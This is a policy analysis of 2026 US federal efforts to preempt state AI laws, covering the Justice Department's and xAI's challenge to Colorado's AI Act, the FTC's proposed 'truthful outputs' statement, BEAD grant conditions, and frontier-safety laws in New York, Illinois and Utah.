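In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI Act. The department's press statement did not mention the task force, and its complaint did not mention effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The law firm thinks the intervention could still be a result of Trump's order. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused states such as Colorado of coercing "our nation's technological innovators" into making harmful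 products. Her main objection, quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), was that the law forced companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The department did not use the interstate commerce theory, which would have let it argue most directly that the law's economic costs were too high.

In November 2026 the Justice Department created another task force, which will coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the group as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

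### The list of "onerous" laws and the FCC

The order required the commerce secretary to evaluate existing state AI laws, identify "onerous" ones that conflict with the order's policy, and refer suitable targets to the task force. Like the AI Action Plan, which criticized "burdensome" laws, the order gives no general test for which laws qualify. But the secretary must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution, for example the First Amendment. The secretary may also identify state laws that promote innovation.

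For frontier safety, the instruction about disclosure matters more than the one about truthful outputs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, so the administration could challenge them as compelled speech. Courts are generally more willing to let governments make companies disclose plain facts than opinions, so a duty to report an incident should be easier to defend than a duty to explain how a company thinks about catastrophic risk. The order names neither law and does not claim that either is unconstitutional.

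The Commerce Department had published nothing by April 24, six weeks after the deadline. According to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), the department's spokespeople did not respond to questions about the delay. A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months. Matthew Ferraro, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, told Axios that the administration was "still very much trying to find its footing" on AI regulation. Axios added that agencies had little time to develop novel policies that would survive in court.

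With a published list, states would have known which laws the administration considered unacceptable. Without one, the White House contacted legislators in Republican states such as Utah about individual bills, an approach Axios called "whack-a-mole". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026) reviewed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws. It covered the order, the legislative framework and the FTC's proposal, but did not mention a Commerce Department list.

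The missing list also delayed the FCC. Within 90 days after the list is published, the commission's chairman must open a proceeding on a possible national standard for what AI developers report and disclose, which would override conflicting state laws. A binding standard could weaken SB 53 more than most of the order's other measures, because reporting and disclosure are most of what SB 53 requires. The FCC could set a weak standard and prevent California from requiring more.

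The order requires the FCC only to consider an AI standard, not adopt one, and the FCC may have no authority over AI. If it did adopt a standard, a company that challenged it or a state that wanted to keep its own law could ask a court to decide whether the FCC had that authority before considering any argument about growth.

### Broadband money and other grants

Trump also revived the idea of using BEAD broadband grants as leverage, an idea the Senate had removed from the budget bill in July 2025. The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, the money left over after states have paid to build networks. States could spend this money on things like digital literacy or helping people afford devices, if the federal government allows it.

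The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, expects about $21 billion, half of the program's money, to remain. Divided equally among the 50 states, that would be $420 million each. The $500 million that Senator Cruz said was at stake in his version would be $10 million each. Actual shares would vary widely, but most states would find a threat of this size much harder to ignore.

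The order cites the section of the broadband law that covers remaining funds, and applies the exclusion only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That limit may matter because Congress created BEAD in 2021 without any condition on state AI laws, and a grant condition must be related to the program's purpose. Trump told NTIA to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. The connection is weak, since a rural home can get broadband whether or not its state makes AI developers publish safety frameworks. A state could also point to the Senate's vote against a similar condition, although courts usually give little weight to proposals that Congress did not pass.

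NTIA has repeatedly put off the decision. Its head, Arielle Roth, said on March 6, five days before the deadline, that the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June she told a House subcommittee that guidance would come during the summer. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) describes the notice NTIA issued on September 3. The notice opened a new round of construction projects for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance".

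Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) notes that that guidance will also have to specify which states lose money because of their AI laws. An NTIA spokesperson said the agency first wanted a better idea of what the new round would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that the round can take up to 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's approval. If each stage takes that long, the round will end around June 2027.

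The new round also reduces the amount the administration can withhold. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, leaving roughly $12 billion to $15 billion of the $21 billion.

All states have had to wait, including those without any AI law that the administration dislikes. Six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, wrote to the Commerce Department to demand the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). When Keith reported their letter on September 30, the department had still not set the rules for excluding states.

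ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published six months after the order, found that states were increasingly regulating AI. The threat of losing money clearly did not stop states in general, though some legislators may have dropped or softened bills because of it.

Beyond BEAD, Trump told every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could require states not to enact AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. A state that already had such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. The order set no deadline for this review. Any resulting condition would still need authority from Congress, which the Transportation Department lacked when it lost the Rhode Island case over immigration conditions.

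### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

Trump directed the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commission voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to propose a statement and seek public comment, almost four months after the deadline.

Suppose an employer buys an AI system to rank job applicants, and a state law leads the developer to adjust the scores to reduce differences between racial groups. The FTC presumes that the employer expects the most accurate ranking the system can produce. If the developer doesn't disclose the adjustment, it may be deceiving the employer, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The state law would then require something that federal law prohibits, and federal law would prevail.

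In its announcement, the FTC (2026) accuses some states of imposing "their own patchwork of regulations" on AI and uses Colorado's AI Act as its example. It argues that federal law "impliedly" preempts such laws wherever they conflict with federal regulation. This is a claim of implied preemption because the FTC Act contains no clause that overrides state AI laws.

The theory depends on a broader idea of deception than the FTC's traditional cases, which concern false or misleading claims about a product. Steptoe explains that the proposal extends deception principles to how developers design and optimize their models. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of the objectives users ask for or reasonably expect.

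The preemption argument has a weakness, which is that it depends on the developer's objective being "undisclosed." A developer that told the employer how it adjusted the scores could obey both the state law and the FTC Act, unless the state law forbade it to disclose the adjustment. The meaning of a "truthful" output is also unclear in this example, because a job applicant's score is a prediction, and if it rests on biased records, an adjustment might make it more accurate.

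The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, urged the FTC to withdraw the statement. EPIC (2026) objected that the FTC had not shown that complying with state law is deceptive, and that the agency "lacks authority to preempt state laws".

EPIC is right that the FTC cannot override a state law by issuing a policy statement. But this does not fully answer the theory, because the preemption would come from the FTC Act itself. If a court agreed that the act forbids what a state law requires, the act would preempt the state law whatever authority the FTC had. EPIC's objection about deception is therefore more important, because the two laws do not conflict if compliance with the state law deceives nobody.

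In joint comments, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), Public Knowledge and another advocacy group argue that the FTC's statement would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. They say the statement's proposed disclaimers would make this worse, and its vague wording would let officials privately put improper pressure on AI companies. Trump's order accuses states of interfering with AI outputs, and the groups make much the same accusation against the FTC.

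The proposal was partly out of date when it appeared. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the FTC's main example was a set of rules Colorado had already repealed when it replaced its AI Act in May. The theory also has little bearing on the laws most relevant to catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, but it does not require them to change a model's truthful answers. Even if courts accepted everything in the FTC's statement, most of SB 53 would probably survive.

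### The legislative framework of March 2026

The order's call for legislation is its most promising route to lasting preemption. Trump told his AI and science advisers to recommend a uniform federal framework that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. He also wanted the framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities.

The advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on three subjects:

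- child safety;
- computing and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable reforms to permits;
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The order left room for other exceptions but included none for frontier safety laws, so preemption on these terms could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The exceptions also cover only the proposed legislation, so they do not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

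The White House published the four-page framework on March 20, 2026, and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", the same aim as in the order. Axios described the framework as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and expected congressional Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that could win votes from both parties.

The 2025 moratorium failed partly over the wording of its exemptions, and the framework is too short to settle similar questions. One is whether an exception for "child safety" covers a chatbot law that protects adults as well as children.

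EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. After the order, Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, had argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That objection does not apply to the framework, which is a request for Congress to act. The dispute over the framework is about how much protection a federal law should provide if it displaces state laws.

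### Has any court ruled?

By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the administration's theories of preemption. Colorado replaced its AI Act on May 14, before any court decided the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In its November 29 review, Broadband Breakfast still treated a ruling on the department's or the FTC's theory as something to watch for.

A federal court in Minnesota has ruled in a related case, but on narrower grounds. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of real people, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. In August, the Justice Department supported xAI with a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk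 in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) calls the decision a defeat for both xAI and the Justice Department. But the judge's main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue. He also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favored the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. The company had not argued that federal law preempts Minnesota's.

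The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how courts would treat a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Minnesota law is also awkward to attack in the name of growth or competition with China, because banning fake nude images does little to slow frontier model development. xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that Minnesota can enforce the law in the meantime.

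## Colorado: the AI Act that was challenged and replaced

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, on May 17, 2024. Almost exactly two years later, before the act's main duties had taken effect, he signed a narrower law that replaced it. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act only weeks earlier, but state officials had wanted to change it since 2024, and most of the new text existed before either suit. The replacement therefore seems to be less a response to federal pressure than its timing suggests.

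### What the 2024 act required

The act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make such decisions or are a substantial factor in them. Unlike SB 1047 and SB 53, it did not address weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control and had no compute threshold, so a simple program for ranking job applicants could be high-risk.

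Governor Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring how people use AI. Colorado's act regulated AI according to how it was used, so it applied to ordinary employers, landlords and lenders as well as AI developers.

Developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed a company had taken reasonable care if it completed a list of steps. A developer had to give deployers the documents they needed to assess a system and publish an account of how it managed the risk. A developer that discovered a system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

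Deployers had more duties. They had to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. They also had to tell consumers about the system's role in a decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2024) put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

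While the legislature was considering the bill, BSA, a software trade group, praised its focus on high-risk uses.

### Two years of doubts and delays

Polis had "reservations" when he signed the act. In a statement quoted in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), he worried about its effect on an industry that was "fueling critical technological advancements". He also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation and deter competition. Weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it.

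The first attempt, SB 25-318, failed in the spring of 2025. It would have removed the duty to repeat an impact assessment within 90 days of a substantial change to a system, but required the assessments to cover more risks, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025). That May, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress from Colorado asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027.

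Polis called a special session in August 2025, partly to deal with the act. Weiser called the act "really problematic" that month. Caldara, Chilson and colleagues (2025), a group of free-market and technology advocates mostly from outside Colorado, asked legislators for a brief pause, arguing that existing law already protected consumers in most cases. Competing bills failed, and the legislature only moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

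### The estimate of 40,000 lost jobs

The most prominent cost estimates came out the same month in *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), written for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that describes itself as "a leading voice for free enterprise". Young, McKennie and Hereford projected the act's effects by feeding assumptions about costs and investment into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies.

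| What they assumed | Projected effect in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Venture capital growth falls by 17 percent | 328 fewer jobs, $61 million less GDP |
| Venture capital growth falls by 39.6 percent | 764 fewer jobs, $143 million less GDP |
| The whole technology sector's growth falls by about 40 percent | 30,359 fewer jobs, $5.5 billion less GDP |
| Spending on personnel technology rises by 10 percent | 1,480 fewer jobs, $171 million less GDP |
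| Production costs rise by 1 percent in six industries | About 40,000 fewer jobs, over $4 billion less GDP |

The two venture capital figures come from Jia, Jin and Wagman's study of the GDPR. One of them, 39.6 percent, was the fall in the amount raised in an average deal. Young and colleagues applied almost the same percentage to the growth of Colorado's entire technology sector, which made the projected job loss about 40 times larger. The GDPR result does not support that step, because most of a technology sector's output does not depend on new venture deals.

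The 40,000-job estimate depends on the assumption that costs rise by 1 percent. Young and colleagues call this assumption "highly conservative" and say they chose it partly because data were scarce. It is not conservative compared with the California estimates for similar privacy rules, which were below 1 percent of revenue even for a $5 million business in the first year. They also applied it to whole industries, including large hospitals and insurers, in every year from 2026 to 2036.

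Opponents of the act often left out these assumptions. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the study "projects the law will cost Colorado 40,000 jobs". They also attributed to the study the 1 percent fall in productivity that they used for their highest national estimate. Young and colleagues took that figure from a Florida study by the James Madison Institute and describe it as an assumption.

The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece, repeats the figures of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion. It also cites a Colorado Chamber Foundation report for the claim that the act's passage helped start a "tech-exodus". No company had yet had to comply with the act, so any companies that left Colorado were reacting to what they expected.

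The main objection to these numbers is that they leave out the act's possible benefits. Young and colleagues acknowledge that they generally did not analyze effects on consumers. If impact assessments had stopped a faulty system from rejecting qualified tenants or workers, the gain would not appear in their results. The act's costs could still have been substantial, especially for small firms that had to pay for assessments and legal advice, but the study does not show that the state would have lost 40,000 jobs because of them.

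### The xAI suit, claim by claim

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act's start date. The company argued that its chatbot, Grok, was a high-risk system because customers use it for tasks such as screening résumés and processing mortgages. It brought six claims under four parts of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

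**Free speech.** The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" but exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that these provisions would both restrict and compel its speech by forcing it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on race. The argument is more persuasive for a chatbot's answer to a political question than for a score a bank uses to refuse a loan.

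xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, objected that the act applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. It also argued that the act's burden on interstate commerce far outweighed its local benefits. The Supreme Court's decision on California's pork rules makes both arguments hard to win, and xAI acknowledged that Grok has many registered users in Colorado.

**Vagueness.** The company complained that the act did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and left their meaning to the attorney general. Critics outside the case had made the same point. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* gives the example of software that filters out incomplete job applications, which might or might not have counted as high-risk. Clear regulations could have solved much of this.

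**Equal protection.** xAI's last argument was that the exemption for diversity wrote discrimination into law without enough justification.

xAI also used the economic argument. It warned that the act would impose "enormous burdens" on the AI industry and put Colorado's politics ahead of the "imperative of American AI dominance". That was not one of its constitutional claims, and a court could consider it only indirectly, mainly when weighing burdens on commerce.

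### Why the Justice Department chose equal protection

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and the judge agreed the same day. The department's complaint focused on equal protection. The department argued that the act required an employer using AI to watch for unequal results and fix them, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In its view, employers would adjust their systems according to race or sex to avoid liability, so Colorado was pressuring companies to discriminate.

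Colorado had a possible answer, because a company can often reduce an unequal result without treating anyone differently by race, for example by dropping a question that does not predict job performance. The act also covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. The diversity exemption was harder to defend because it excused discrimination done for certain purposes.

The department had a procedural reason to choose this claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The judge relied on that right when he allowed the department to join.

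The Justice Department raised growth and competition mainly in its publicity. In its announcement (Justice Department, 2026), Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate tied "America's success in the AI race" to "removing barriers to innovation". The claims in the complaint did not require proof that Colorado's act slowed anyone down.

### What replaced the act

The legislature passed SB 26-189 in May 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026) reports a House vote of 57 to 6, compared with 41 to 22 for the original act. Rodriguez sponsored both laws.

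The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None, but existing discrimination law still applies |
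| Developers | Documents for deployers, a public statement and reports to the attorney general | Documents for deployers and notice of important updates |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk management program, impact assessment and annual review | No such checks, but records kept for three years |
| Notice to consumers | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavorable decision | Correction of data, and human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
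| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation |

The provision that gives companies time to fix violations expires in 2030, and the attorney general need not offer that time to a company that violates the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The new law is broader in a few places. Alston & Bird points out that it drops the old act's exemption for small businesses that use AI. This is surprising after two years of complaints about the burden on small firms, but the new duties are much lighter. The legislature also removed conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In addition, a contract cannot make a developer or its customer pay for the other's discrimination.

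General-purpose chatbots can be exempt from the law if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid such decisions. xAI could probably use this exemption for the ordinary version of Grok, but less easily for a version it sold to employers for screening résumés.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) argues that the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements", including the duty of care, risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. These requirements concerned discrimination, so removing them did not weaken any protection against catastrophic AI risks.

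EPIC's objection is well founded. The deleted duties were meant to find a biased system before it harmed many people, but most of the remaining rights depend on an individual who has already lost a job or a loan. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the system rejects women twice as often as men, which an impact assessment might have revealed. Once the harm has occurred, people can still sue for discrimination, and the records that deployers must keep could help the attorney general investigate.

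State regulations may restore some of the detail. Byte Back (2026) describes draft rules of August 11 that would set standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and for what counts as meaningful human review. The rules would also extend duties to "midstream" developers, companies between the original developer and the final user. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) schedules a hearing for October 26, and the law requires final rules by January 1.

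### Why Colorado changed its law

The two suits probably did not determine the new law's content. Polis formed a working group in October 2025, and it released its proposal in mid-March 2026, before either suit was filed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the legislature adopted the proposal "nearly verbatim".

Federal pressure may still have influenced the working group. While the group was meeting, President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, and the order created a task force to sue states. The suits may also have helped the bill pass in time. When xAI sued, legislators had not introduced a bill, and their session was due to end in about five weeks. Jenner & Block predicted that the Justice Department's involvement might spur new efforts to amend or delay the act. But the approaching June 30 start date gave legislators a reason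 to act even without the lawsuits.

Business opposition had a longer influence. *Colorado Act Legislation* (Taft, 2026) describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiations between supporters of regulation and people worried about costs. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. State leaders took up that concern in their May 2025 letter, which asked for a solution that would not drive business away. It is harder to tell how much lobbying changed their minds, because Polis had already expressed similar doubts when he signed the act.

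The act's defects made those complaints more effective. Its central terms were unclear, it covered very different kinds of businesses, and even its sponsor wanted revisions within weeks. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez could therefore support a rewrite without abandoning regulation altogether. In the same session, the legislature also passed a chatbot safety law that includes protections for teenagers and rules for responding to users at risk of suicide. This law is only weak evidence of resistance to Washington, because Trump's order had barred his advisers from proposing to override state laws on child safety.

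Colorado's leaders probably backed away from the AI Act because of the economic argument and the law's poor definitions, with the federal government adding urgency near the end. The economic argument succeeded in Colorado despite poor estimates because the worry about broad rules on AI use was reasonable.

### What became of the suits

The clearest federal effect was on enforcement. On April 27 the court approved an agreement that prevents Weiser from enforcing the original act or any replacement passed in the same session. He also cannot open an investigation into violations that occur before the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order protects every company, not only xAI.

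xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request, and it may revise its complaint. If the state adopts the rules on January 1, 2027, xAI will have until January 29. The new law will therefore probably begin with a period in which Colorado cannot punish violations.

The revised complaint would have to be quite different because the replacement law omits algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity, which were the basis of the equal protection claims and much of the free speech claim. xAI could still challenge the new disclosure duties as compelled speech or argue that the law burdens interstate commerce. As of November 16, 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing, with no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of the claims.

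## New York, Illinois and Utah: state bills after the order

Within seven months of President Trump's order against state AI laws, New York and Illinois enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and a similar bill in Utah failed after the White House opposed it. Democrats control the governments of New York and Illinois, and Republicans control Utah's. All three measures borrowed heavily from California's SB 53.

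| | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 | Utah: HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at which most duties apply | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | At least $500 million |
| Main addition to SB 53's approach | Faster incident reports and registration with a new state office | Annual independent audits | Child protection plans for chatbots |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
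| Outcome | Signed December 19, 2025, and amended March 27, 2026 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Never received a final House vote |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | None |

### How New York weakened the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose later campaign for Congress drew industry-funded spending against him. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered some models with a computing cost above $5 million that were made by "knowledge distillation", which uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

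Developers would have had to publish safety documents, take steps to follow them and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* summarizes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous September, contained a similar ban.

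Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal as a "complete rewrite" of the legislature's bill and links it to the influence of AI developers. Negotiations seemed to stall because Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators thought it weakened the bill too much. Legislative leaders eventually won some concessions.

Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the agreed amendment on March 27, 2026.

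The amendment removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster. The limit for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and for each later one it is $3 million instead of $30 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so the higher fine for repeat violations may be one of the concessions legislators won.

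The final law also uses annual revenue to decide which developers have the most duties, whereas the June version used computing costs. A new company that raised $1 billion from investors, spent $100 million of it on training a model and had few customers would have faced the full requirements under the June version. Under the final law, it must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a safety framework. Only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. The revenue test protects start-ups from compliance costs, but one of them could build a dangerous model before it earns enough to face the full requirements.

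Industry pressure contributed to these changes. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes them to a clash between the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office presented the signing as a victory "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". It is harder to tie a particular deletion to a particular company.

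The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the closer match with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". New York had addressed part of the complaint about patchwork laws without action by Congress. It did this by moving toward California's weaker rules, which gave developers lighter duties as well as consistency.

### What the final New York law requires

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original act. Most of the new duties match those in SB 53, including the duties to publish a safety framework and regularly summarize the risks of using models internally.

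The main difference is how quickly developers must report incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's short reporting deadline applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents. The state defines these in much the same four ways as California, and most of the definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe. A repeat of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported in New York either.

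New York also assigns oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. The statement lists the company's addresses, contacts and major owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years. Large developers share the office's running costs. The filing requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because a company does not have to prove that its model is safe before filing. In 2028, the office must publish its first report on incidents and possible changes to the law.

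### How Illinois would audit developers

Illinois kept the disclosure model but required someone outside the company to check it. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 on May 22, 2026, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the House approved it unanimously five days later. Most Republican legislators therefore supported the kind of law the White House wanted to stop.

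The bill's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. He said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois.

Illinois's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company reaches the revenue threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the safety framework requirement also starts in 2028, while the whistleblower rules and a disclosure to the state start a year earlier.

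An auditor would compare what a developer promised with what it did, a check that SB 53 does not require. Suppose a company promised in its framework that outside testers would check, before every major release, whether the model could help people make biological weapons. The auditor could ask for the test records, check their dates and find out whether anyone had skipped a step.

The audit would measure compliance, so a company with a vague framework could pass while taking serious risks. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which may discourage harsh findings. Still, an outsider who can examine internal records should make it harder for a company to publish a strong framework and ignore it.

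The audits' cost should be modest for the companies involved. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a developer at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share from a larger one. Developers below the threshold would pay nothing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York, so the audits would also add little duplication. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' laws very similar apart from the audits.

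Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that the states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A shared standard weakens the claim by supporters of preemption that companies face a chaotic patchwork of laws, at least for frontier safety, though they can reasonably object that Illinois has made a decision for the whole country.

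### What the White House told Utah

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report safety incidents to Utah's AI policy office within 15 days, the same deadline as in California. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting dangers could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay, according to a summary by Better Utah.

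HB 286 also required a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least one million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. Fiefia said his inspiration was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family claims in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

The White House's written objection to Utah's HB 286 was one sentence long. In *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a memo dated February 12, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo did not mention a cost, a conflict with federal law or a provision that Utah could change.

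Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the memo went to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him not to advance the bill. An unnamed source told Axios that one official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him. *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025) reports that two months earlier, Cullimore had predicted that Trump's order would not interfere with Utah's plans to govern how AI interacts with consumers.

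Utah legislators offered more explanation than the White House did. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, mentioned federal concerns about national security but did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz also sympathized with the administration, objecting to states using their laws to tell the federal government what to do on national security.

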